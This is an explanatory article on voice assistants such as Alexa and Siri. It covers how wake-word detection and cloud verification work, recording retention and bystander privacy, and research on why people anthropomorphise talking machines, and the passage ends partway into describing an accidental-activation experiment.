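# Voice assistants and unease: always-on listening, consent, and machines that seem to have a mind

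## How a voice assistant works, and what makes people uneasy about it

A voice assistant is software that waits for speech, works out what the speaker wants and answers in a synthetic voice. Apple put Siri on the iPhone in 2011. Amazon's Alexa followed in 2014 inside the Echo, a loudspeaker with microphones that people keep in kitchens and bedrooms. Most owners use these systems to play music, look things up and control lights or other household devices.

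A voice assistant's microphone has to stay on in rooms where people mostly talk to each other, because a request can come at any moment. The assistant also answers in speech, so many users respond to it partly as if someone were there. The listening and the speech make people uneasy for different reasons, which people often mix up when they complain that a speaker is "always listening".

### One request, from microphone to stored history

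Amazon's *Alexa Privacy and Data Handling Overview* (2018), a paper for business customers, follows the question "What is the weather in Menlo Park?" through the company's system.

The Echo's microphones are on before anyone speaks. The device stores what they pick up in an audio buffer, a short stretch of temporary memory that newer sound constantly overwrites. Software on the speaker compares this sound with the acoustic pattern of the wake word, "Alexa", which has to come before the device treats speech as a request. The software transcribes nothing at this stage, but a close enough match starts the rest of the system. Apple's *Hey Siri* describes the equivalent detector on an iPhone, which analyzes about a fifth of a second of sound at a time.

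After a match, the Echo's light ring turns blue and the device starts sending audio to Amazon's servers, beginning with a fraction of a second from before the wake word. The servers run larger models on the same audio to check whether somebody said "Alexa", a step known as cloud verification. If they don't detect the word, they stop processing and end the stream.

If they agree, speech recognition software turns the sound into several candidate sentences, each with a confidence score. One candidate in Amazon's example was "watt is the whether in men lo park". A second program takes the best candidate and identifies an intent (getting the weather), a place (Menlo Park, which becomes the postcode 94025) and a time (today). It passes these to a skill, a small application that an outside company may have written. The skill receives the content of the request but no recording. It fetches the forecast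 and composes a reply, which text-to-speech software turns into speech. Meanwhile, the servers have been estimating when the question ended so they can close the stream.

Amazon stored the voice recording of the exchange, the transcript the system had selected, the text of the answer and data about the intent it had chosen. Customers with personal devices could read and replay their own history in the Alexa app.

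Apple's engineers describe a different arrangement of the early steps, in which a low-power chip runs a first, permissive detector and discards any sound without the trigger phrase. A larger model on the phone's main processor then rechecks any sound that passes. On personal devices, another model compares the voice with a profile of the owner. A last check, a form of addressee detection, uses the whole utterance to judge whether the speaker was talking to the device. On recent hardware, all of this checking happens on the device, without sending sound to a server. An Echo has to send a possible false trigger to Amazon to check it.

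In a missed activation, the device fails to respond to its wake word. In an accidental activation, it starts to capture speech as a request when nobody said the wake word. Apple's engineers give "seriously" and "cereal" as phrases that sound like "Siri", and Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* mentions the name "Alex". It also counts the word "Alexa" coming from a television as an accidental activation. In that case, the detector has matched the right sound, but nobody in the room has asked for anything.

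### The assistants of late 2026

In 2014, the iPhone 6 responded to "Hey Siri" only while charging. Apple removed that limit in the next generation, whose low-power processor could check for the phrase all day. The larger change came in 2025 and 2026, when Amazon and Apple rebuilt their assistants around generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT.

Alexa+ is the new version of Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. Amazon (2026) reported in October that hundreds of millions of customers were using the new Alexa and talking to it two to three times more. Alexa+ is free with a Prime subscription (Hively, 2026, *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*), and it launched in Japan on 29 October (the Japanese technology site ケータイ Watch, 2026, *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料*).

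Apple (2026) announced its own rebuild, Siri AI, in June. It arrived with the iPhone's iOS 27 software in September (Christoffel, 2026, *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*), and Apple added more languages on 26 October. Apple built the underlying models with Google and its Gemini models, according to TelcoNews. Google has its own assistants, Google Assistant and Gemini, and OpenAI offers a voice mode in ChatGPT.

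Newer voice assistants differ from the older generation in several ways that bear on people's unease. In 2018, Alexa sorted each request into an intent and handed it to a skill, whereas Alexa+ will take almost any question and carry on a conversation. It may also remember something a user mentions, such as a liking for Thai food, and use it later. Siri AI can draw on the owner's messages, emails and photos. Amazon tells customers that Alexa+ can sound excited or empathetic when a favourite team wins or loses, and owners of Apple's newer devices can adjust how expressive Siri's voice is.

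Echo users also need the wake word less often than they used to. In 2018 Amazon offered an optional Follow-Up Mode, which let the Echo accept another request after answering without a second "Alexa". Joining Alexa+ now turns the mode on for every compatible Echo a customer owns, and it stays on if they later leave Alexa+, unless they switch it off.

### What "it is always listening" can mean

Amazon uses "listen" in three senses when it rebuts the belief that Alexa records everything. It says that Echo devices "listen for" the sound of the wake word without "listening in" on conversations, and that customers will always know when Alexa "is listening" to a request. The companies' critics are no more careful with the word. Someone who says a device "is listening" could be making at least five separate claims, and Amazon's and Apple's devices differ on most of them.

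| What "listening" can mean | Amazon Echo | Siri on an iPhone |
|---|---|---|
| The microphone is on | All the time, until someone presses the microphone-off button | All the time, if the owner has turned on "Hey Siri" |
| The device holds sound for a moment | All the time, in the audio buffer | All the time, in a similar buffer |
| Sound goes to the company | After a detected wake word or a button press, and for follow-up requests | When the phone does not process the speech itself |
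| The company keeps the sound | Yes, unless the user chooses otherwise | Only if the user opts in |
| A person hears it | For a very small sample of requests | Apple may review some transcripts, and more if the user opts in |

A person who complains that the speaker is always listening is right about the microphone and the buffer. Amazon is also right when it answers "No" to the question of whether Alexa records all conversations, but that answer is about storage, which is a different issue.

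Fortune (2017), relying on the companies' statements, put the buffer at about one second. What the companies save lasts far longer. According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, customers can choose to have recordings deleted automatically after 3 or 18 months, or to save none, in which case Amazon still keeps the transcripts for 30 days after the last exchange in a conversation. Google's users can opt in to deletion after 3, 18 or 36 months, according to EMARKETER's *Siri’s privacy-first AI upgrade gives Apple a trust advantage*.

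Apple's policy looks stricter on audio and looser on text. According to Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, which dates from February 2026 and so predates Siri AI, the company stores no audio by default but may keep transcripts for up to two years under a random identifier not tied to the user's account. It may keep reviewed transcripts, a small share of the total, for longer. If users opt in to help improve Siri, Apple may also store their recordings, according to its *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*.

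In human review, employees or contractors go through users' requests to check or improve the system. In Amazon's example, a reviewer notices that Alexa mistook a question about the weather in Austin for one about Boston. Though its purpose is ordinary engineering, human review is the kind of "listening" most like eavesdropping, because a stranger hears the user's words.

Accidental activations don't follow the order in the table, because sound gets past the wake-word stage without anyone having asked for it. Amazon tells customers that they can find and delete audio from these "false wakes" in their Alexa history, so at least some of it is stored.

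Nearly all of this rests on the companies' own accounts. Fortune considered the fears overheated in 2017, provided the companies were telling the truth. An owner can check the light, the stored history and, on an Echo, the red lamp that Amazon says cannot be powered at the same time as the microphones. Researchers can see when a speaker sends data over the network, but encryption hides the contents. Owners cannot see what happens on the servers. Apple says outside experts can verify its promise not to store users' personal data on Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle part of Siri AI's work.

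### Who is in the room

The account holder sets up the device, accepts the terms, chooses how long the company keeps recordings and can play them back. Those choices also apply to a partner or flatmate, who may talk to the speaker every day without ever having seen its settings. Amazon files recordings under the account, so the account holder can replay what the flatmate said. In turn, anyone who uses the household's Alexa devices may be able to access the notes the account holder asked Alexa+ to remember.

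Children use the same speaker under rules their parents set. In the United States, Amazon asks a parent for permission before anyone in the household can use skills meant for children under 13. A voice profile can give a child a restricted version of Alexa.

A bystander is anyone whose speech a device may capture although they neither own it nor set it up. Dinner guests are bystanders, as are flatmates and children when they talk near the speaker but not to it, and people on the other end of a phone call taken in the same room. Bystanders have usually agreed to nothing and may not know the device is there. Apple's check for the owner's voice helps a little on a phone, since a stranger saying "Hey Siri" should not wake it. But once the owner wakes it, the microphone picks up whoever is nearby.

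### Capture, and the impression of a mind

Some of the unease about voice assistants is about who receives people's words, how long they keep them, and what they use them for. This worry would be just as reasonable if the device never made a sound, as with a wiretap. The assistant's voice causes a different unease. Anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities such as feelings or intentions to something that is not human, can make a speaker seem like a presence in the house, with attention and perhaps opinions. This can happen without any recording. A satnav, for example, can sound like somebody even if it keeps nothing its passengers say.

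A smart speaker that talks unprompted can cause unease both about always-on listening and about machines that seem to have a mind. Suppose a couple are arguing in the kitchen about a friend called Alex, and their Echo lights up and says it doesn't know the answer to that. The detector mistook "Alex" for "Alexa", cloud verification failed to reject the match, and the software replied to its best transcript of part of the argument. To the couple, it is as if a third person had interrupted, and people who interrupt have normally been following the conversation.

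That inference is wrong about the Echo, which had stored only a moment of sound before the match. But the couple would be right to think that part of their argument had gone to Amazon. The interruption is good evidence that the device recorded them but poor evidence that it has a mind, even though it feels like equally good evidence of both.

Cloud verification also skews which false activations people notice, because they remember the ones where the speaker responds aloud. When verification catches the error, the stream ends without a response, so a couple with their backs to the counter may never learn that the speaker sent any audio.

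Voice assistants that accept follow-up requests can also respond to speech not meant for them without mishearing the wake word. Amazon acknowledges that if a user asks Alexa a question, gets an answer and then speaks to someone else in the room, Alexa may treat the remark as another request.

### What researchers have studied

For *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (2023), Seymour, Zhan and colleagues searched four databases in the autumn of 2021. They screened 1,230 results, added 22 papers they already knew of, and ended with 117. They assigned each paper one primary concern. Privacy was the most common, with 50 papers. Social interaction, which covers anthropomorphism and people's relationships with the devices, had 29. Together, these two concerns account for about two thirds of the 117 papers.

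The next most common topics were accessibility, with 13 papers, the gender that assistants project, with 12, and the social order of the home, such as who controls a shared speaker, with 7. Three papers covered misinformation. Accountability, transparency and conflicts of interest had one paper each, which is little attention given that the same few companies build the assistants, run the shops behind them and hold the recordings.

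These figures measure researchers' effort and do not rank what troubles the public. The review suggests that some worries may simply be easier to quantify, as 67 per cent of the empirical privacy work used quantitative methods. Of 85 papers with human participants, 94 per cent drew wholly or mostly on North America and Europe, and none recruited people living in China. All the work in the review predates generative assistants.

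Seymour and colleagues found that participants understood quite well that a device could constantly listen to its surroundings, but could not tell when it stored a recording or what the company did with it afterwards. Some were unsure whether the mute button silenced the microphone or the loudspeaker. Participants in some studies distinguished between a machine analysing their speech and a person doing so. Bystanders had no effective way to opt out. Seymour and colleagues doubt that a light or a mute button can ever resolve these privacy concerns, because users cannot verify that either one works and have little trust in the companies that make the devices.

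The findings of the 29 papers on social interaction were less settled. The category was originally called "anthropomorphism," a name dropped because the papers covered much more. In one study, older adults treated the assistant as a person when they were being sociable with it and as an object the rest of the time. People often kept personifying assistants after learning how the software worked, so ignorance of the software is not enough to explain the impression of a mind.

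## Why people treat a talking machine as someone, 1966 to 2012

People often treat software as someone even when they know it is software. The classic case is ELIZA, a conversational program with no voice, which Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described in January 1966. The user typed a sentence on a typewriter, and a computer some distance away typed a reply on the same typewriter.

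ELIZA looked for keywords in a sentence and applied rules to the words around them, without any representation of what the sentence meant. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, works through the example "It seems that you hate me". A rule for sentences with "you" somewhere before "me" splits it into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The program drops the opening, changes "you" to "I" and "me" to "you", and puts a stock phrase in front, which gives "What makes you think I hate you". The rule would handle any other words between "you" and "me" in the same way. When a sentence had no keyword, the program typed a filler such as "Please go on" or brought back something the user had typed earlier.

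ELIZA's keywords and rules were in a script that a programmer could replace. The famous script made it reply like a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns patients' own statements back to them. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can get away with seeming to know nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the request has some purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum pointed out that this assumption comes from the speaker, who also credits the other party with knowledge and insight. In an interview in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he compared the exchange to small talk at a cocktail party, where a guest who hasn't really understood a remark can still give a suitable reply and keep the conversation going.

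The reactions to ELIZA alarmed Weizenbaum. Some users were very hard to convince that no human was typing. His secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months and knew what it was, asked to try it. After a few sentences she asked him, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" Berry and Ciston (2024), who research ELIZA's history, quote this account from 1967 and a later one from 1976, in which Weizenbaum concluded that very short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

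That is a strong description of what the secretary did. She asked Weizenbaum to stop reading over her shoulder, and someone writing a diary might ask the same without believing that the diary understood. Her request is better evidence that she wanted privacy from him than that she saw a mind in the program. The record is also thin. Berry and Ciston found several differently worded versions of ELIZA's best-known conversation, which was with an unhappy young woman. They suspect that Weizenbaum drew on more than one conversation, and note that later writers have confused the young woman with the secretary. But other people took the program seriously too. Weizenbaum recalled psychiatrists in the Cambridge area who were won over at once and urged him to develop it for their patients.

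The tendency to read more understanding or empathy into a program than its workings justify is now called the ELIZA effect. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare it to seeing faces in clouds. Language ordinarily comes from people, who have beliefs and feelings, so coherent and responsive sentences give the impression of a speaker even to a reader who knows there isn't one. If that is right, an assistant needs neither a body nor a voice to seem like someone, as long as its words fit the occasion.

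### Computers as social actors

In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves, Youngme Moon and their colleagues at Stanford replaced anecdotes of this kind with experiments. They took a known fact about how people treat each other, put a computer in place of one of the people, and tested whether the fact still held. They called the resulting theory "computers are social actors".

People are kinder about someone's performance when that person is the one asking. In the 1994 politeness experiment, a computer tutored Stanford undergraduates by showing them 20 facts about American life, gave them a 12-question test, told them they had got eight answers right, and praised its own teaching. Ten students then rated the session on the same computer, ten on an identical computer in a different room, and ten on paper. The designers had removed almost everything that might suggest a person. The computer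 had no voice or picture, and it referred to itself as "this computer", never "I".

Students who rated the tutoring computer on that same computer gave it 5.6 on an index out of ten, while those who moved next door to rate it gave it 4.5. The first group's answers also varied less, which the experimenters took as a sign that these students were telling small lies to be polite. They were apparently being considerate to the computer even though it had no feelings to hurt.

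In an experiment on synthetic speech that Nass and Kwan Min Lee published in 2001, extroverts and introverts visited a bookselling website where a computer voice read out reviews. Nass and Lee made the voice sound extroverted by making it louder and faster, with a higher and more varied pitch, or introverted by doing the opposite. The voice was clearly artificial, but participants still recognised its personality and preferred the voice that matched their own personality. They also thought better of the book reviews when the voice matched. *The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, 2026) notes that other work by Nass, with Katherine Isbister, supports the opposite preference, for a machine whose personality complements the user's. It isn't settled which personality people like in a machine, but in both cases they responded to it as a personality. According to *Talking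 body*, a study of how voice and body affect people's perception of artificial agents, the Stanford researchers also found that people applied human gender stereotypes to computers and preferred computers that flattered them.

Reeves and Nass explained people's social reactions to machines by evolution. For nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was alive and usually human, so the brain developed fast, automatic reactions to social behaviour and no way of exempting machines. They distinguished these reactions from anthropomorphism, which they took to be a conscious belief, sustained with effort, that a thing has human qualities. The social reactions require no such belief. They wrote that "it is belief, not disbelief, that is automatic".

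Under this theory, if text on a screen is enough to make people polite, a voice with no body should be more than enough. Owners should thank the speaker, hear a personality in it and find it awkward to interrupt, whatever they believe about how it works. Reeves and Nass also held that everyone reacts this way, regardless of knowledge or experience, so the reaction should not wear off.

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, tested this last claim. Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment from the original scripts in the Netherlands in 2022, with 132 participants instead of 20 in the two computer conditions. Both groups rated the tutor 5.7, and they did not differ in how much their answers varied. Heyselaar's explanation is that people react socially to a technology while it is new and stop once it becomes ordinary. The students of the early 1990s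 used computers daily, but mainly for word processing and e-mail, and a machine that praised itself was new to them.

The failure to find the effect is solid, given how small the first experiment was. The explanation is less secure, because Heyselaar tested only one old technology and so did not vary novelty. Also, both groups in 2022 scored as high as the supposedly polite group in 1994. If people had simply stopped being polite to computers, both scores might have been near the lower, franker figure. Heyselaar raises the possibility that people now assume computers share everything through the cloud, so those who moved next door were being polite too, which would fit this pattern. Different students and a different computer could also explain the higher scores.

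For voice assistants, the 2022 result is mainly a reason not to call people's social responses to machines "automatic". The desktop program avoided the word "I" and gave few social cues, so its failure to bring out politeness doesn't show that a talking machine would fail too. Dregger and colleagues regard the core of the theory as sound and treat desktop computers as a possible exception.

### When people reach for a mind

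In 2007, Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo published a theory that uses three factors to explain when people anthropomorphise and when they don't.

The first factor, elicited agent knowledge, is the knowledge that comes to mind most easily. People know much more about being human than about being a dog or a thermostat, so human motives are the readiest explanation for anything that acts. People can correct this first guess if they know something better about the thing in front of them. The other two factors are motives. Effectance motivation is the need to understand and predict one's surroundings. Treating an erratic device as if it wanted something gives its user a way to guess what it will do next. Sociality motivation is the need for company, which makes people who lack human contact more inclined to find it elsewhere.

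Dregger and colleagues open their paper with a survey by Shark Robot, a company that makes robotic vacuum cleaners. More than half of 8,000 users had named their vacuum cleaner, and 63 per cent of those said it had a personality. The survey isn't representative, and the company has an interest in people growing fond of its products. Still, the theory can easily account for these users, since the device moves about the home by itself and its route is hard to predict.

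The three-factor theory predicts that how much a bodiless voice seems like a person will vary with the listener and the moment. The speaker should seem more like a person to someone who lives alone than to someone in a crowded flat. It should seem like an appliance when it does exactly what its owner expects, and more like a person when it lights up and talks without being asked. The couple whose Echo interrupted their argument first explained the interruption by imagining a mind in the device, and knowing about wake-word detectors would have given them another explanation.

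The theories disagree about whether explaining the technology changes how people react to it, which matters for design and public education. If Reeves and Nass are right, explanation changes only what people say about the speaker. If Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo are right, explanation and experience should weaken the impression that the speaker is someone, though lonely or puzzled users will tend to slide back into it. Heyselaar's result fits the second view better. A proposed revision of Reeves and Nass's theory moves towards that view. According to *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust*, its proponents think that people who deal with machines often enough develop separate habits for them, which gradually replace the habits they carried over from dealing with people. An owner who has given a speaker curt orders for years, as many do, might then be following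 a social script that applies only to speakers.

### How closely people's responses match

The strong form of the Stanford theory, that people respond to machines as they do to humans, can be tested by comparing the two responses. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, pooled 146 studies in which people dealt either with an artificial agent, such as a chatbot or robot, or with a human who did the same task equally well. They reported each difference as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A negative figure means the response was lower for the agent than for the human.

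| Response to the partner | Hedges' g | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the partner as able to act intentionally | −0.71 | Yes |
| Helping or sharing | −0.65 | Yes |
| Holding the partner responsible for outcomes | −0.51 | Yes |
| Seeing the partner as competent | −0.46 | Yes |
| Moral engagement, such as guilt | −0.38 | Yes |
| Liking the partner | −0.35 | Yes |
| Feeling that the partner is really there | −0.28 | Yes |
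| Saying that one trusts the partner | −0.11 | No |
| Acting on that trust | −0.02 | No |
| Disclosing personal information | +0.03 | No |

The results in the top half of the table contradict the strong claim. In economic games, people shared less money with an agent than with a human, felt less guilt towards it and perceived it as having much less agency. There is still support for a weaker claim, that people show machines some consideration. Zhou and colleagues cite work in which participants compensated an agent that others had left out of a ball-tossing game, though by less than people usually compensate a human. *One size fits all?* reports that participants also treated robots less considerately than people, even after the researchers had adapted the task to suit robots.

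The bottom of the table is more relevant to a microphone in the kitchen. People think less of the machine than they would of a person, but they tell it just as much. The disclosure figure comes from only nine studies, but they give strong statistical support for there being no difference. If this holds in homes, an owner's low opinion of the speaker's mind does not limit what the owner tells it.

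Having no body may even help an agent. The competence gap was −0.67 for physical agents such as robots and −0.23 for virtual ones. In studies that asked participants to imagine an interaction, people rated an agent's relational qualities, such as rapport and empathy, well below a human's (−0.71). This gap disappeared when participants really interacted with the agent. So people who say in a survey that they could never grow fond of a machine may be poor judges of how they would feel if they lived with one.

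The results behind these averages vary a lot, particularly for likeability and perceived agency, and most of the experiments were single sessions in a laboratory or online. None used generative AI, so Zhou and colleagues offer their figures as a baseline for the period before it. Trials with current voice systems begin only in 2024.

### Why a humanlike machine can be unpleasant

None of this explains unease, since people who are polite to a computer or name their vacuum cleaner seem quite happy about it. The best-known account of when a humanlike machine becomes disturbing is a 1970 essay by Masahiro Mori, a Japanese robotics professor, in an obscure journal. The authorised English translation, *The Uncanny Valley*, did not appear until 2012.

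Mori imagined a graph with human likeness along the bottom and people's affinity up the side. An industrial robot arm sits near the origin, since it doesn't look human and people feel little for it. A toy robot with a face and limbs is higher up. Affinity rises with likeness until the thing is almost human, then drops below zero before recovering at the healthy living person. Mori put a realistic prosthetic hand near the bottom of this valley. It passes for real until someone shakes it and feels the cold, limp grip. Movement makes the peaks higher and the valley deeper. Mori described a robot at the 1970 world's fair in Osaka with 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face. If its smile formed at half speed, it looked creepy instead of happy.

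The essay contains no measurements, and its graph illustrates a hunch. Researchers have since found the effect often enough that few now dispute it, but they disagree about its cause.

Mori didn't discuss voices, so any prediction about them extends his idea. The obvious prediction is that the flat, slightly robotic speech of the early assistants was safe, but that nearly perfect speech risks sounding eerie. The Osaka smile suggests what might go wrong, such as a laugh or a pause that comes a fraction too late. Mori advised designers to aim for the first peak, where likeness is moderate. But he also guessed that the eerie feeling is an instinct that protects people from nearby dangers such as corpses. A voice from a plastic cylinder has no cold skin, so on that explanation it shouldn't set off the instinct very strongly.

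The American psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner thought people's unease came from the mind they perceive behind a machine's appearance. Earlier research had found that people judge minds along two dimensions, perceived agency (how far they see a thing as able to plan, decide and act by itself) and perceived experience (how far they see it as able to feel). In *Feeling robots and human zombies* (2012), Gray and Wegner proposed that perceived experience is what unnerves people in a machine.

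In their first experiment, 120 people recruited in subway stations and dining halls watched a 12-second video of a robot called Kaspar. Some saw its childlike face and others saw only the wiring at its back. Those who saw the face reported mild unease, 1.77 on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely), compared with 1.32 for those who saw the wiring. They also thought the robot more capable of feeling pain and fear, but no more capable of planning or self-control, and this perceived capacity to feel partly accounted for the unease.

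The second experiment matters most for voice assistants because it removed the body. Forty-five people read about a fictional supercomputer, the Delta-Cray. One version described it as a more powerful ordinary computer, another as able to plan, control itself and act independently, and a third as able to feel hunger, fear and other emotions. Unease averaged 1.22 for the ordinary computer, 1.36 for the one that could plan, and 3.27 for the one that could feel. The difference between the first two was well within chance.

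A third experiment reversed the idea by having 44 people read about a man who was normal, unable to plan or unable to feel. They found the man who couldn't feel the most unnerving, rating him 2.88, compared with 1.98 for the man who couldn't plan and 1.88 for the normal man. Gray and Wegner concluded that people expect humans to feel and machines not to, and are disturbed when either violates that expectation.

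The Delta-Cray findings warrant caution. Each group had about 15 people, who met the machine only as a paragraph on a questionnaire and had to take its emotions as given. The paragraph named hunger and fear, and a powerful computer that feels these might worry people for reasons that have little to do with violated expectations. According to *Mind reading machines*, later studies have also found that people accept feeling machines less readily than planning ones and often find them eerier. But in other research on humanoid robots, people found a robot eerier when they saw less of a human mind in it and, above all, when they saw little use for it.

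Stein and Ohler (2017), in *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind*, tested the idea with a conversation instead of a description. They showed 92 people a virtual-reality scene with two digital characters. According to ZME Science, the characters discussed the hot weather, and then the woman complained about having too little free time and about a friend who was late. Every participant saw the same recording. Stein and Ohler varied only whether they told people that humans or a computer controlled the characters, and whether they said the characters followed a script or acted on their own. People found the scene eerier when they believed the characters were autonomous artificial intelligences. They did not differ in how humanlike or attractive they rated the characters, so appearance can't explain the result.

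These characters were also expressing feelings, which may be why their autonomy was disturbing even though autonomy is part of agency, which Gray and Wegner's account treats as harmless. When a machine recites a script, the sympathy in it belongs to whoever wrote the lines. Without a script, the sympathy seems to be the machine's own. Agency might therefore be harmless in a machine that plans a route but disturbing in one that says it is sorry.

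For a voice with no body, this predicts little unease about an assistant that sets timers or even runs the whole house. Unease should begin when the voice sounds as if it feels something, and grow as users stop believing that a person wrote its words. Both are more likely with Alexa+ than with the older Alexa, which mostly spoke lines that developers had prepared.

ELIZA seems hard to reconcile with this account. It typed that it was sorry to hear that a user was depressed, yet its users wanted to carry on, and it was Weizenbaum who was unsettled. Gray and Wegner offer an answer by separating how people treat a thing from what they seriously judge it to be. They point out that a driver can comfortably call a car upset, but a car that really was upset would be unnerving. ELIZA's users may have been doing what the driver does. The owner of a talking speaker may likewise be comfortable chatting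 with it and thanking it for months, until some remark makes the owner wonder whether the machine means it.

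## Waiting for the wake word, 2011 to 2020

When Siri arrived on the iPhone in 2011, users had to press the home button before speaking to it. The press made it clear that the next words were a request, and Siri received no sound the rest of the time. A few people said "Hey Siri" as they pressed the button, and Apple later used recordings of them to train its first detector for the phrase. By the end of 2014, an iPhone 6 on its charger responded to "Hey Siri" and an Echo responded to "Alexa" without a button press.

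A voice assistant without a button has to judge all day, from sound alone, whether somebody has just called it. A missed activation mostly wastes the user's time, but an accidental one can send private speech to a company even when the device has no defect and nobody has hacked it. Two research teams measured accidental activations in 2019 and 2020, and their papers are still the best independent evidence of how often these activations happen.

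### From sound to a score

In 2017 Apple published a detailed account of its "Hey Siri" detector. The microphone takes 16,000 readings a second, and software condenses them into frames that each summarise about a hundredth of a second. A neural network takes about twenty frames at a time and estimates the probability that the sound belongs to each of about twenty classes. Most of the classes are fragments of the phrase, such as the beginning of the "s", and the rest cover silence and other speech.

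The fragments also have to come in the right order. Number them from 1 upwards. For each fragment i at each moment t, the detector computes

F(i, t) = max{ s(i) + F(i, t−1), m(i−1) + F(i−1, t−1) } + q(i, t)

The term q(i, t) measures how well the sound at time t fits fragment i, and F(i, t) is the best total score for a phrase that has reached fragment i by then. A speaker at fragment i was either already on it a moment ago or has just moved on from the fragment before, so the formula uses the higher-scoring possibility. The terms s and m adjust the score to reflect how long people usually hold each sound. The total for the last fragment is the detector's score, which peaks just after someone finishes saying "Hey Siri".

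The detector measures how closely the sounds match the wake phrase, regardless of what the words mean. "Hey, seriously" has most of the right sounds in the right order, so it gets much of the score. Apple's engineers choose the score needed to wake Siri.

### Inside an Echo

*Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (Schönherr, Golla and colleagues, 2020) describes the wake-word thresholds of a first-generation Echo. The researchers took control of the speaker's operating system and captured the keys that encrypt its traffic, which let them read what it sent to Amazon.

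The Echo's wake-word model took up less than 2 megabytes but used about half of the processor's time. Amazon had separate models for the wake words "Alexa", "Amazon", "Echo" and "Computer", and for different languages and regions. The software gave each candidate sound a score between 0 and 1.

If the score was above 0.57, the Echo accepted the sound as the wake word and started recording. If it was between 0.1 and 0.57, the Echo logged a near miss, left its light off and sent no audio. The threshold for acceptance dropped to 0.43 while the Echo was playing music or handling a call, presumably because the wake word is harder to pick out over other sound.

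The next step was cloud verification, which Amazon had added in May 2017. To help with this check, the Echo sent the servers the location of the supposed wake word in the audio.

The servers took only a second or two to reject a false wake word, but by then the Echo had uploaded about half a second of sound from before the supposed wake word and about a second of the word itself. Television dialogue runs at about 130 words a minute, so half a second holds roughly one word. If the servers made the same mistake as the Echo, the upload could last ten seconds or more, enough for about twenty words.

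The Echo sent microphone audio to Amazon only while its light was on, and traffic patterns suggested the same was true of all the other speakers except one from the Chinese company Xiaomi. Even with its light off, that speaker seemed to upload sounds that nearly matched its wake word, so that the servers could override the device's own detection.

The Echo also had a safeguard against advertisements that contain its name. Before sending anything, it checked sounds against a list of 50 acoustic fingerprints, which are compact summaries of particular recordings, mostly of Amazon's own commercials. The servers checked the audio against a longer list. If someone said "Alexa" on live television, Amazon would detect a sudden peak of identical audio from many homes and order the devices to stop. The Echo also periodically reported its fingerprint matches to Amazon. Schönherr and colleagues point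 out that Amazon could use these reports to work out what a household watches, though they found no sign that it did.

### Why fewer missed activations mean more accidental ones

If Amazon lowered the Echo's usual threshold from 0.57 to 0.43, a mumbled "Alexa" that scored 0.5 would wake the device, but so would any other phrase that scored 0.5. Some genuine wake words score lower than some other phrases, so no threshold can separate them perfectly. Lowering the threshold reduces missed activations but increases accidental ones, and raising it does the reverse. Apple counts accidental activations per hour and missed activations as a share of attempts.

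Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav (2026), who work for Samsung, measure a similar trade-off in *Not All Speech Is Intent*. They studied software that runs after the wake-word detector and is meant to catch its mistakes. They tested it on 3,667 interactions with a commercial voice assistant, which human annotators had labelled as intentional or accidental. The software dismisses an activation only if its confidence that the activation was accidental reaches a threshold, so a higher threshold here lets more activations through.

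| Confidence needed to dismiss an activation | Accidental activations caught | Genuine requests in clean audio wrongly dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 55% | 6% |
| 0.90 | 25% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 3% | 0% |

The last column is based on only 100 clean recordings. The trade-off was much worse for requests with background noise, unclear pronunciation or other problems. At 0.85, the software dismissed 21 per cent of them.

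A better detector can reduce both kinds of error at once, and one way to improve it is to give it more information. Sigtia, Bridle and colleagues (2020), a team at Apple, had their detector accept clear cases immediately but wait for the words after the trigger phrase in doubtful ones. Delaying the decision for 3 per cent of genuine activations cut the share of missed ones by 66 per cent, but the response was slower in the doubtful cases.

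Apple also uses a second, lower threshold. If a sound scores between the two, the iPhone becomes more sensitive for a few seconds so that it responds if the user repeats the phrase. This works because people who get no response tend to try again, and sounds that resemble the phrase by chance seldom occur twice in a row.

A company has some reason to prefer accidental activations to missed ones. Someone who says "Alexa" and gets no response knows at once that the product has failed, while many accidental activations end before anyone notices. But Apple found accidental activations of the iPhone annoying enough to add its check for the owner's voice. In 2018 Apple reported that with this check the phone activated accidentally about once a month, but missed about 5 per cent of genuine requests. It had tested the system on 2,800 hours of podcasts and other audio, a little under four months, so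 the monthly figure probably rests on about four accidental activations.

Most smart speakers cannot use the owner's voice in this way, because they are meant for visitors and the rest of the household too. Schönherr and colleagues note that a voice profile on a smart speaker personalises the answers but does not affect whether the speaker activates. A phone's low rate is therefore a poor guide to a speaker's, even when the same company makes both.

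Academic researchers usually fix a tolerable rate of false alarms and then compare how many wake words each detector misses. *Multichannel Keyword Spotting for Noisy Conditions* (2025) uses 0.1 false alarms an hour, and *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* (2026) sets its threshold to stay under 0.5 an hour, or one every two hours. These limits are for laboratory comparisons and do not describe any speaker on sale. In April 2020 Google began letting users adjust the sensitivity of its speakers.

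### Thirteen days of audio in a soundproof room

Schönherr and colleagues tested how often commercial smart speakers activate by accident. They put eleven of them, from eight manufacturers, in a soundproof chamber about a metre from a loudspeaker and attached a light sensor to each device's activity light. The loudspeaker played all the wake words at intervals, and if any device failed to respond, the system restarted every device.

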